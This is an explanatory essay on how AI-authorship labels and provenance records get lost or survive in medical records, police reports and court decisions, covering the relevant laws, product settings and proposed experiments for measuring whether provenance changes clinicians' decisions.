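In an invented example, a hospital's AI summary says "penicillin allergy", with an AI-authorship label and a link to the intake form. A doctor copies the two words into an admission note, and a colleague copies them from there into the discharge letter. The family doctor's staff type them into the practice's records, and later the family doctor repeats them in a referral to a specialist. If each of these four handovers keeps the label 80% of the time, the share of such statements that reach the specialist with a label is:

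0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41%

For 90% to keep their labels all the way, each handover would have to keep about 97%.

Losing some labels can mislead readers more than having none. Suppose the specialist receives 100 statements written by AI and 100 written by people. Of the AI's statements, 41 keep their label and 59 lose it. A specialist who assumes that unlabeled text came from a person would be wrong about 59 of the 159 unlabeled statements, or 37%. Without any labels, the specialist would have no reason to make that assumption.

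Attribution survives copying better because it is part of the sentence. A doctor who copies "patient reports a rash after penicillin as a child" also copies the source. But summarizing the note again can remove it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested this kind of loss in mem0 and LangMem, software that condenses conversations into stored notes for AI systems to use later. The software recorded tentative hearsay as established fact. The tests used invented data about a fictional user, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is in practice. The paper recommends that such products store a user's statement as tentatively as the user made it.

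Health records can easily go through several rounds of summarizing. Language Log's *Recursive summarization* gives the example of Ambience Healthcare, whose software drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The company also sells a chart summarizer. When it summarizes notes that the software drafted, a link in the summary can lead the reader to a passage that AI also wrote. The reader may take this passage for a doctor's own observation unless the note is also labeled.

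Nobody seems to have published a count of how often clinicians copy AI text from one note to another, or how often they copy the label too. The closest evidence concerns computer code. Zindulka and colleagues cite studies in which people who program as part of other work often mistook copied code for their own. A hospital could measure the problem by searching later notes for long passages that match its stored AI drafts and counting how many of those notes have a label. This would miss text that a clinician had reworded.

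### Provenance data in health records

FHIR, HL7's format for exchanging health records, is designed to prevent this loss by storing provenance as data. It divides a record into units called resources, such as one lab result or one care plan. HL7's AI guide, which is still at the trial stage, puts its AI code inside the resource, so when one hospital sends a lab result to another, the code goes with it.

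The optional process record goes into a separate resource called Provenance, which points to the resource it describes. In HL7's fullest example, an AI system interprets a lab result and drafts a care plan. The Provenance resource attributes only the interpretation to the AI, not the measurement, and identifies the person who verified the output.

Because the two resources are separate, a program can fetch the lab result without its Provenance. The blog post *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025) lists three solutions:

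1. Software reads the code on the lab result as a sign that it should search for a Provenance resource.
2. The sender embeds the Provenance inside the lab result, so the two can't become separated.
3. The receiving program requests both at once, with a search option called "_revinclude".

Embedding protects best against loss but makes every copy larger. The other two methods work only if the receiving software looks for the Provenance, and the guide requires only that the software recognize the code.

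All three solutions work best with structured data, where each fact has its own field. If AI adds a diagnosis to a report, a label can mark only the diagnosis. Free text is harder to label because one field may contain a whole note. HL7's examples include an AI-written text field for the follow-up to a procedure. If a nurse adds two sentences to that field, the label still covers the whole field, so a reader can't tell which sentences the nurse wrote.

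Copying text out of a labeled field causes the opposite error. The clipboard normally copies the words but not the code, so the new note looks as if the doctor typed it. Under the guide, the new note should also have the code, because AI influenced it. The software can't add the code unless it can identify where the words came from, which it could do by tracking what users copy and paste. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a research tool that similarly keeps a history of writers' prompts and the AI's contributions.

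Such tracking would work only within one system or between systems built to share it. A doctor can still read a fact in an AI summary and type it into another system or dictate it in a letter. No software would record where the fact came from, and the doctor may not remember.

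## Disclosure rules and audit records in courts, policing and medicine

Some laws and court rules now require people to disclose their use of AI, and a few also require them to keep a process record. Readers see a disclosure as they read, whereas a process record lets someone reconstruct later how a text was produced, if they have a reason to look and permission to see the record.

Suppose an officer tells a driver he was swerving and had probably been drinking. The driver says "yeah" now and then to show he is listening, and the AI-drafted police report states that he admitted drinking. The digital rights group EFF has asked whether police software might misread a "yeah" in this way. A notice that AI helped write the report could make a prosecutor warier of the whole document, but it wouldn't identify the mistaken sentence. With the recording and the AI's first draft, a defense lawyer could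 show where the sentence came from and how weak the evidence for it was. But these records won't help the driver if he pleads guilty before anyone checks them.

### California's rule for police reports

California requires both disclosure and a process record. SB 524, in force since January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663, covers police reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed it and that the facts are true.

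For as long as the police agency keeps the report, it must also keep the AI's first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings, if any, the draft was based on.

An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), required the notice on every page. The final law also lets agencies put it in the body of the text, so a lawyer who receives only two pages of a report may not get the one with the notice. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's policy for implementing the law, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still calls for the notice on each page.

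The notice has the same wording whether AI wrote the whole report or one paragraph. In *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, a press release from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, the head of the public defenders' association that sponsored the bill argued that judges, juries, lawyers and defendants "deserve to know who wrote the police report". The notice can't show them who wrote which parts, but comparing the first draft with the signed report can come close to showing it.

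The committee's analysis includes a medical error that such a record could expose. A healthcare worker testified that an AI system had described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" because the patient had mentioned pine needles in their yard. Readers would have had little reason to doubt the note, but checking it against the conversation would have revealed the mistake.

Two police associations opposed the bill. Supporters of AI drafting argue that it gives officers more time in their communities, but the committee noted that the only randomized trial of this claim found no measurable time savings. That makes it harder to argue that record-keeping would deprive the police of a large benefit.

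### Draft One before and after the law

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes police reports from the audio of camera recordings. EFF's 2025 investigation found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Axon described this as a deliberate design choice. When the governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that departments would have to get Axon to change the product, have officers save the drafts themselves, or stop using it.

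Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a new feature, scheduled for December 2025, that stores the original draft. The feature is off by default so that agencies can update their policies first. An agency therefore complies with the law only if an administrator has turned the feature on or the agency saves the drafts some other way. A second setting deletes each draft when the recordings it was based on are deleted. An agency that keeps reports longer than recordings would break the law by using this setting, and Axon advises such agencies to leave it off.

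Draft One still doesn't save the officer's later edits, but anyone with the first draft and the signed report can see which words changed, though not who changed them or in what order. A more serious gap is that Axon doesn't store the extra details an officer can type or dictate before the software writes the draft. It records only whether the officer gave any. If the first draft states that a driver smelled of alcohol, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the officer supplied this or the model made it up, unless someone mentioned the smell aloud on the recording.

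Officers can also use Draft One to generate a report from typed details alone. The law's definition of AI mentions camera recordings and dictated reports, so it may not cover these drafts.

Agencies can have Draft One automatically insert a disclosure notice in a report's header or footer, but officers can delete it before they submit the report. The audit trail would still show that they had used the software, so a supervisor who compared it with the report could catch the undisclosed use of AI.

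Axon also offers agencies ways to make officers read their drafts. One setting requires them to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement without correcting anything. Another setting inserts absurd errors, such as a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. Deleting these shows that an officer has at least looked at the text, but a plausible error such as "admitted drinking" is much harder to spot.

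Finally, when the officer signs, Axon's default statement has them confirm that the report matches their recollection. However, Spearing and colleagues' experiment suggests that reading an incorrect AI report can impair the reader's memory.

Utah has a similar law, SB 180. According to EFF, it requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that the report is accurate, but California's law goes further and requires police to keep the first draft. A defense lawyer in Utah will therefore learn that AI was involved but may have no draft to compare with the report.

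### How judges use AI summaries

LawNext, a legal technology news site, describes a December 2025 survey of 502 randomly selected US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% said they used AI in their judicial work, but only about 22% used it daily or weekly. About 30% used it for legal research and 15.5% for document review. 7.3%, or roughly eight judges, used it to summarize text or audio.

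The share of judges who rely on AI summaries is probably higher than 7.3%, because AI research tools often summarize cases when they answer legal questions, and judges may not know what their staff do. One judge was "not certain" whether staff used any AI. Another allowed it only inside two established research services, and only to summarize large amounts of material. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy for their chambers. A judge without one could unknowingly base an opinion on a clerk's AI summary, and so could not disclose it.

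Xavier Rodriguez, the judge who wrote *Judging AI*, also co-wrote the survey. In the Texas election case, he compared an intern's summary of testimony about curbside voting with one by Merlin. The intern had summarized one witness on one day, while Merlin took seconds and drew on several witnesses. Both summaries cited the transcript throughout. Rodriguez found the intern's more focused and would have preferred to include it in an opinion.

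The two summaries also give different impressions. The intern's ends by noting that curbside voting may take 45 minutes or more, while Merlin's doesn't mention how long it takes. Merlin's describes curbside voting as standard practice and states that its security "is considered to be on par with" indoor voting, naming the witness who thought so only in the citation. The intern also presented one witness's account as a general description of the process.

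The two had different tasks, so the comparison can't show which is the better summarizer. But the 45 minutes could matter in a case about access to voting, and neither a notice that AI wrote Merlin's summary nor links to the testimony Merlin used would have shown the judge that the 45 minutes were missing.

### Canadian rules for judges and lawyers

Canadian judges don't normally have to tell the parties that they used an AI summary. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary, published new guidelines in October 2026. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that a judge's own use of AI typically needs no more disclosure under these guidelines than help from a law clerk or a spelling checker. Courts as institutions, however, must be transparent about which tools they use and be ready to explain how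 they evaluated them and what safeguards apply.

This disclosure covers the tool rather than individual texts, so the losing party could find out that the court had approved a summarizer, but not whether the judge had used it on their testimony.

Judges have long relied on clerks' memos without telling anyone, so comparing AI summaries with those memos is reasonable up to a point. But a judge can ask which parts of the transcript a clerk skipped, and after months of working with that clerk learns what they tend to miss. A judge can get something similar from software only if the software records which documents the model read.

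According to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Guidelines Regarding Lawyers' Use of AI* (2025), Canada's Federal Court expects lawyers to declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph of a document. A lawyer who files an AI summary of testimony should therefore disclose it, while a judge who relies on one usually need not. One defense of the difference is that judges publish reasons, which the parties can challenge, but those reasons won't necessarily show what a summary left out.

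Quebec's courts have been more restrictive. In March 2026, a newspaper reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a decision that cited invented cases. By September, the province's courts had adopted joint guidelines. Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that the guidelines allow judges to use AI to rephrase or translate text they have already written and to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to analyze facts, assess evidence or draft their reasons.

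A summary of testimony is hard to classify under these rules. If a judge asks where witnesses discuss waiting times, the AI finds information. If the judge asks what the witnesses said about curbside voting, the AI also selects the testimony worth repeating, which is close to assessing evidence.

One workable compromise is to use the summary as an index. Canadian Lawyer reports that one court lets law clerks use AI summaries to navigate published cases, but not cite the summaries directly. Rodriguez used Merlin's summaries in much the same way. The rule works only if people open the record afterwards, and a signed opinion doesn't show whether they did.

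### An award based on cases that did not exist

A Quebec arbitration shows that a decision can carry a responsible person's name without any guarantee that its sources are real. In August 2025, an arbitrator issued an award in a dispute between an association of care homes and the province's health agency, and the Quebec Superior Court annulled it in April 2026. According to the University of Ottawa, the award's reasoning appeared to rest on several court decisions and legal writings that did not exist. An opinion article in the Tribune, *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, adds that each linked precedent led to a completely different judgment.

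The arbitrator was personally responsible for the award, but that did not ensure that anyone opened those links before it was issued. Opening any one of them would have exposed the problem.

The court ruled that an arbitrator can't delegate the power to decide to a third party, let alone a language model. It drew on the Canadian Judicial Council's first guidelines, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), which open with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. But the court could only infer from the false references that the arbitrator might have used AI, which a process record could have confirmed or ruled out.

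An AI notice might have given the parties an earlier reason to check the citations, but the links proved them wrong. It is also unusually easy to prove that a case was invented. One judge in the US survey described a clerk who asked AI for a legal memo and found that 10 of its 11 cases were fake. If the arbitrator had instead relied on an AI summary that omitted half of a witness's evidence, every link could have led to a real document and the award might still stand.

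### What appeals can show about JudgeGPT

The largest trial of AI in courts is the best evidence on how using AI affects judges' output, though it did not study disclosure. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, along with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

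Judges who received the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took the general course. The specific training also shifted their use toward tasks such as summarizing and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. However, a summary is easy to verify only if the judge has read the document, and judges with heavy caseloads may want a summary because they haven't read it.

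Mehmood and colleagues had figures on resolved cases for each district but not for each judge, so they compared districts with more and fewer trained JudgeGPT users. A district with median exposure resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, or 6.3% of the average. Appeal rates, which the researchers use as a rough measure of quality, fell slightly, and they conclude that the extra speed did not seem to make decisions worse.

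The lack of a sharp rise in appeals is weak evidence that judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes, though a sharp rise would have been a warning sign. In an invented example, a court makes 1,000 decisions a year and 100 losing parties appeal. AI then causes 20 more wrong decisions, which lead to five additional appeals. But ten losing parties who would have appealed accept the result because the decisions are written more clearly. Appeals fall to 95 even though the court made 20 more mistakes. JudgeGPT may have made the judges' writing clearer, since the quality of their opinions improved slightly on one of the trial's measures.

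Losing parties can also appeal only if they can afford it and can identify grounds. A witness may notice that a judgment doesn't mention their testimony, but can't tell whether the judge considered and rejected it or read a summary that left it out.

Appeals don't measure reliance either, because a judge who copies correct AI output may face fewer appeals than one who ignores it. The trial's chat logs would be more useful. Researchers could check whether wrong statements in JudgeGPT's answers reappear in the judges' opinions.

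### Exemptions for text a human has reviewed

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses AI to generate a message about a patient's health. The patient must receive a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for contacting a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message.

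Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains a similar exemption. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has both undergone human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or organization. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date Article 50 would start to apply.

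| Rule | Does human review remove the notice? | Process record required |
|---|---|---|
| SB 524 (California police reports) | No, the officer must also sign | First draft and audit trail |
| SB 180 (Utah police reports) | No, the officer must also certify accuracy | No first draft |
| AB 3030 (messages to California patients) | Yes | None |
| Article 50 (text published to inform the EU public) | Yes, if someone takes editorial responsibility | None under this exemption |

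Neither AB 3030 nor this part of Article 50 would require a notice on the summary that says "penicillin allergy", because its reader is a doctor rather than a patient or the public. If a California hospital used AI to write the patient a letter about the allergy, AB 3030 would require a notice unless a doctor reviewed the letter.

The argument for these exemptions is that a responsible person has taken responsibility for the text. Nobody expects a notice on a letter that a doctor has adapted from a template and signed. The patient has someone to question and, if necessary, sue. A notice could lead the patient to think that nobody had checked the letter and to doubt correct advice. The exemption also encourages review, since a clinic can omit the notice only if a provider reads the message.

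This is convincing as an argument about responsibility, but adopting a text doesn't make it accurate. In the pediatric emergency trial, clinicians did not correct 16 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations in the AI drafts they reviewed. The template comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor usually knows from repeated use what a template contains, whereas an AI draft can include a claim about the patient that the doctor has never considered. US intelligence rules require analysts to cite sources even for judgments that they and their agency fully stand behind.

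The exemptions are also hard to enforce. AB 3030 doesn't specify how carefully a provider must read a message, and it doesn't require a record that the provider read it.

Lawmakers could keep the exemption from the notice but require a process record with the first draft, the reviewer's name and the changes they made. Patients would learn little about accuracy from a notice, but an investigator could use the record to find out what the reviewer had missed. Hospitals would have to protect the stored drafts, which contain private information, and doctors may worry that a lawyer will use every uncorrected sentence against them. The record also helps only if someone has a reason to open it, and a patient who receives a second-line antibiotic because of a childhood rash may never suffer a harm that anyone connects to the summary.

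## How to test whether provenance changes a decision

Only a test can show whether doctors decide differently when a law makes a hospital print a notice or keep a first draft. Suppose a patient needs keyhole surgery on her knee, and her surgeon has to decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner afterwards, which most patients don't need after this operation. In one version of her chart, an ultrasound confirmed a past clot in her leg. In the other, she recalls that her leg swelled up after a flight and that her sister thought it was a clot. The AI summary of both charts says "previous blood clot in leg".

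Researchers can use such pairs to measure provenance survival, the degree to which information about a statement's origin affects the final decision. They keep the summary's wording fixed, change only the quality of its source, show the provenance on the screen with the summary, and see whether surgeons decide differently. If surgeons prescribe the blood thinner equally often in both versions, the provenance hasn't survived, even if they all saw the label.

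### Why ratings, clicks and edits fall short

Satisfaction is much easier to measure. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports on an AI scribe, software that drafts a note from a recorded visit. Clinicians gave 86.6% of 494 notes one of the top two marks for accuracy. But a clinician who overlooks an error will rate the note as if the error weren't there.

What people say about their sources is also a poor guide to what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants divided money between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. In Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment, participants underestimated the influence of the AI summaries.

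Clicks show that a reader opened a source, but not why. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who clicked on an AI answer's sources rated its justification lower than those who didn't. The gap was larger for wrong answers (4.08 against 4.87) than for right ones (5.04 against 5.29). The sources may have revealed weaknesses in the answers, or participants may have clicked because the answers already looked weak.

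Edit counts are a poor measure of vigilance, and they also vary widely between people. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026) reports a 2024 pilot at UC Davis in which physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI drafts. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects their habits at least as much as the drafts' errors. Even a count of zero is hard to interpret. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen et al., 2026) set aside 138,196 notes from a Swedish health provider because the log showed no edits. Clinicians may have used those notes unchanged, edited them later in another system or thrown them away.

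### Five stages between a label and a decision

For provenance to change a decision, the reader must notice it, open it if it is behind a link, understand it, remember it until the decision, and then use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the early steps for people who oversee AI systems, who need access to the relevant cues and must then detect and interpret them. The rates in this table are invented, and each is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage.

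| Stage | How to test it | Rate | Cases still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Ask which label was on the screen | 0.9 | 90% |
| Opened | Log clicks on the source link | 0.3 | 27% |
| Understood | Ask who made the statement and on what evidence | 0.7 | 19% |
| Remembered | Ask again just before the decision | 0.8 | 15% |
| Used | Compare decisions for strong and weak sources | 0.8 | 12% |

Only about 12% of cases pass all five stages, although four of the five rates are 70% or higher. If every reader noticed the label, that share would rise only to 13%. Perfect understanding would raise it to 17%, and it would reach 40% if every reader who noticed the link opened it. In this example, a designer would gain most by working on opening first, perhaps by showing the source passage beside the statement.

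The real gain would probably be smaller, because the stages affect each other. The readers who open links now may be the most careful. If everyone saw the passage and understanding fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the total would be 29%, still more than double the original figure.

Real studies also suggest that readers are more likely to notice a label than to open the source behind it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge arguments with different source labels, participants correctly identified the label they had seen 82.2% of the time. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people checked the citations for only about one answer in ten. An attribution such as "sister suspected a clot" avoids this step because it names the source in the text, so the reader has nothing to open.

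### A worked design

A full test of the blood clot example needs six groups of surgeons. Two groups see the summary without its provenance, two see the summary with it, and two read the full record. In each pair, one group's material comes from the chart with the ultrasound scan and the other's comes from the chart with the sister's guess. The table shows the share of surgeons in each group who prescribe a blood thinner, using invented numbers.

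| | Scan confirmed the clot | Sister suspected a clot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, provenance hidden | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| Summary, provenance shown | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Full record | 75% | 35% | 40 points |

A simple measure of provenance survival, constructed here for illustration, divides the second difference by the third:

S = (change in decisions with provenance shown) / (change with the full record) = 15 / 40 = 0.375

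The label therefore preserves a little over a third of the effect that the source has on surgeons who read the full record. S is 0 if the label makes no difference and 1 if it works as well as the full record. It can exceed 1 if a label such as "unverified" makes surgeons more cautious than the full record would.

The table also shows that the label falls short when the evidence is weak. Surgeons with the label then prescribe 20 percentage points more often than those with the full record. When the evidence is strong, the two groups prescribe at similar rates (70% with the label, 75% with the full record). A designer who saw these results would try to make the weakness of the sister's guess more obvious.

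The two hidden groups see identical screens, so they should not differ. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something has gone wrong. For example, the summary may mention the flight in only one version, which would hint at the source.

The full-record groups are the benchmark, so their charts must be identical except for the passage about the clot. If the source makes little difference to surgeons who read the full record, the denominator of S is close to zero and S is meaningless. Researchers can avoid this by running the full-record groups first and keeping only cases in which the source changes decisions. The benchmark also reflects only what well-informed surgeons do, which may not be right. An expert panel might think that far fewer than 35% of the patients with weak evidence should get the drug.

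### How many decisions the test needs

The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two percentages *p* and *q*, the approximate number of decisions per group is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With 70% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 independent decisions per group.

Decisions by the same surgeon aren't independent, because a cautious surgeon will be cautious every time. If each surgeon decides eight cases and the correlation between one surgeon's decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 272 per group. That would still take only 34 surgeons per group instead of 160. Showing each surgeon both strong and weak sources would cancel out much of the effect of their general caution, but after a few cases they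 might guess the purpose of the study.

With 160 independent decisions per group, the 95% range around an estimated S of 0.375 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.65. A study of this size could show that some provenance survives, but would give only a rough idea of how much.

### Planted errors and signal detection

Researchers also need to know whether provenance helps readers reject false statements. To test this, they can plant errors in summaries, give source links to a random subset of readers, and compare how many errors readers catch with and without the links.

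Tests of provenance labels, like tests of automation bias, must also count the correct statements that readers reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a reader who rejects everything surprising loses marks.

Signal detection theory turns the two counts into separate measures of skill and willingness. Let *H* be the share of wrong statements that a reader rejects and *F* the share of right statements that they reject:

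d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader with a higher *d′* (sensitivity) is better at telling correct statements from incorrect ones, and a reader with a lower *c* (criterion) is more willing to reject statements of either kind. The readers in this table are invented.

| | Wrong statements rejected | Right statements rejected | d′ | c |
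|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |
| AI-authorship label | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Note on the source of each statement | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

The AI-authorship label and the source notes both lead readers to catch more errors, but the label only makes readers more suspicious, while the notes help them tell which statements to suspect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies measuring only accuracy or agreement with the AI can miss a shift in the criterion, which is how readily readers judge a statement to be wrong.

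More suspicion can make decisions worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of someone who takes advice from an AI. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the doctor accepts 80% of the AI's right corrections and 40% of its wrong ones, the doctor is right 88.8% of the time. A warier doctor who is equally good at telling right corrections from wrong ones (the same *d′*) accepts 60% of the right corrections and 20% of the wrong ones, and is right only 84.8% of the time. A label that made the doctor this much warier would lower accuracy by four percentage points.

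Summaries contain few errors, so a reader may catch all of them. Catching three out of three gives an *H* of 100%, which makes *z* infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, giving 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Because such figures are rough, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity from several tasks.

The results also depend on who decides which statements are wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The students wrongly followed the AI in 15.6% of decisions when judged by the labels in a public database, but in 7.8% when judged by a new panel of a radiologist and two trainees. Just over half of the drop came from leaving out 23 images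 that the panel considered indeterminate. Experts could likewise disagree about whether "history of stroke" is wrong in a summary when a scan was inconclusive, so researchers should settle such questions before they see how readers responded.

### Weight on advice

A yes-or-no decision can stay the same even when the person making it becomes less confident. A surgeon might become much less sure about the clot after seeing that the evidence was the sister's guess, but still prescribe the blood thinner to be safe. The weight of advice, which measures how much advice shifts someone's estimate, can capture this change.

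Suppose surgeons first put the chance of a previous clot at 10%, and the summary implies 90%. If they end at 74% when the note mentions the scan, the weight is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. If they end at 26% when the note mentions the sister, the weight is (26 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.2. If provenance had no effect, the two weights would be about equal.

The measure doesn't work for people who already agreed with the summary, because their decision can't move closer to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's. Asking for a first estimate may also make people more resistant to the summary than they would be at work, so some participants should make only the final decision.

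*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used a before-and-after design. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. The advice changed decisions, but the trial didn't test provenance survival because it didn't vary the quality of the advice's sources.

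The trial also shows how a source can disappear. The physicians had to read the heart tracing themselves, while GPT-4 received a sentence describing the abnormality. So some of the improvement might have come from the person who wrote that sentence, although Goh and colleagues think this unlikely.

### Making the test realistic and safe

Researchers can test whether provenance still affects decisions after a delay by having some participants decide immediately and others a few days later. If the difference between strong and weak sources fell from 15 points to six, S would fall from 0.375 to 0.15. Participants should be free to reopen the summary, as they would be at work, since a test from memory alone could exaggerate how much the effect fades.

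The groups that read summaries should have as much time as they would on the job. A surgeon with two minutes per chart may open no links, so an experiment without a time limit could overstate how much surgeons use provenance in a busy clinic. The full-record groups need enough time to find the passage about the clot, because otherwise the benchmark partly measures how fast surgeons can search.

A test with a realistic error rate requires many summaries. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. At that rate, readers would have to review about 3,000 drafts to encounter 160 such errors. Researchers usually plant errors more densely, which may make readers more alert. To test for this, they could give a smaller group summaries with a realistic error rate and check whether that group catches a lower share of the errors.

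Nobody should plant errors in a real patient's summary or hide a warning that the doctor would normally see. Researchers can do both safely with invented charts or closed cases. In live care, a hospital can add source notes to randomly chosen summaries, so that no patient's doctor has less information than before. It should still watch for harm, because a bad note could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the patient needs.

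Participants may behave differently if they know the study is about sources. Goh and colleagues told physicians that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but not that it also compared patients by race and sex. Researchers testing provenance could also withhold part of their study's purpose, with an ethics board's approval. Afterwards, they should tell participants which statements were false, since the misinformation experiments suggest that a planted error can stay in memory. They should also not share individual scores with employers, or staff may read much more carefully than usual.

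### Field audits

Experiments show what can happen under controlled conditions. To find out what happens at work, a hospital can compare the source, the AI draft and the final text. Comparing the source with the draft shows what the AI changed, and comparing the draft with the final text shows what the reviewer changed. Comparing the source with the final text shows which errors will reach the next reader.

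In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made the first of these comparisons for 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from recorded and scripted consultations. No clinician edited the notes. Two AI reviewers, told to dismiss any suspected error they reasonably could, confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone calls as if the doctor had examined the patient. These notes presented the patient's own account as the doctor's observation, which gives the next doctor a false reason to trust it.

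When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict review instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that audits its notes before and after adding source links should therefore use the same review instructions both times. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of new instructions for a change in the notes.

Auditors also need to know what the reviewer knew. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed notes from 30,000 encounters and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's input didn't support. Many of these changes may be correct, since a doctor can add a new test result or something a colleague mentioned, but an auditor with only the recording could count them as errors. Most of the researchers have ties to Abridge, which sells the kind of software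 they studied.

Jeong and colleagues sort edits by purpose, and one category is a change in the level of confidence. An audit of provenance should count those edits separately, because turning "pneumonia" back into "possible pneumonia" restores information about the evidence.

Sometimes the recorded source itself misstates what the patient said. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers put 20 interpreter errors into simulated visits, and two AI scribes carried over 11 and 12 of them. Of the ten errors in interpreting patients' words, one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten. A link to the interpreter's words would appear to confirm each mistake, so the auditor also has to understand the patient's language.

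Field audits track what happened to the text but usually don't show how it affected the decision. Hospitals could follow notes that lost their provenance and see how later doctors acted on them. But reviewers don't choose which notes to correct at random, so the notes with restored provenance may concern sicker patients or come from more careful doctors.

### How far existing studies go

In medicine, the closest match to the full test predates AI summaries. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) describes an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues in which physicians read specially written abstracts of drug trials. The researchers varied the quality of the trial's methods (low, medium or high) and the funding notice (none, a government agency or a drug company). According to NEJM Clinician, physicians were more willing to prescribe a drug when the methods were stronger and less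 willing when a company had paid for the trial.

The funding notice lowered physicians' confidence even in large, well-designed trials. Provenance clearly affected their stated decisions, perhaps too much. The experiment can't show whether the effect was too large, because it had no group like the full-record readers to show how much the funding should have mattered.

Later experiments found less of an effect. General practitioners in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* were about equally confident in a trial's conclusions with and without that information. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that a funding notice didn't significantly change how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial, which didn't match their stated attitudes toward the industry.

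Among studies of AI text, *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026) comes closest to testing whether provenance changes a decision. The researchers asked 30 students for their opinions on eight public issues, showed them five short texts on each, and asked again. They then labelled each text as AI-generated or human-written and asked a final time. The labels were correct for half the issues and swapped for the other half. The students found texts with either label about equally helpful.

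This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the text, but it varies who wrote the text without varying the quality of the evidence. Li and colleagues had checked all the texts for accuracy, so students who ignored the labels were no worse off.

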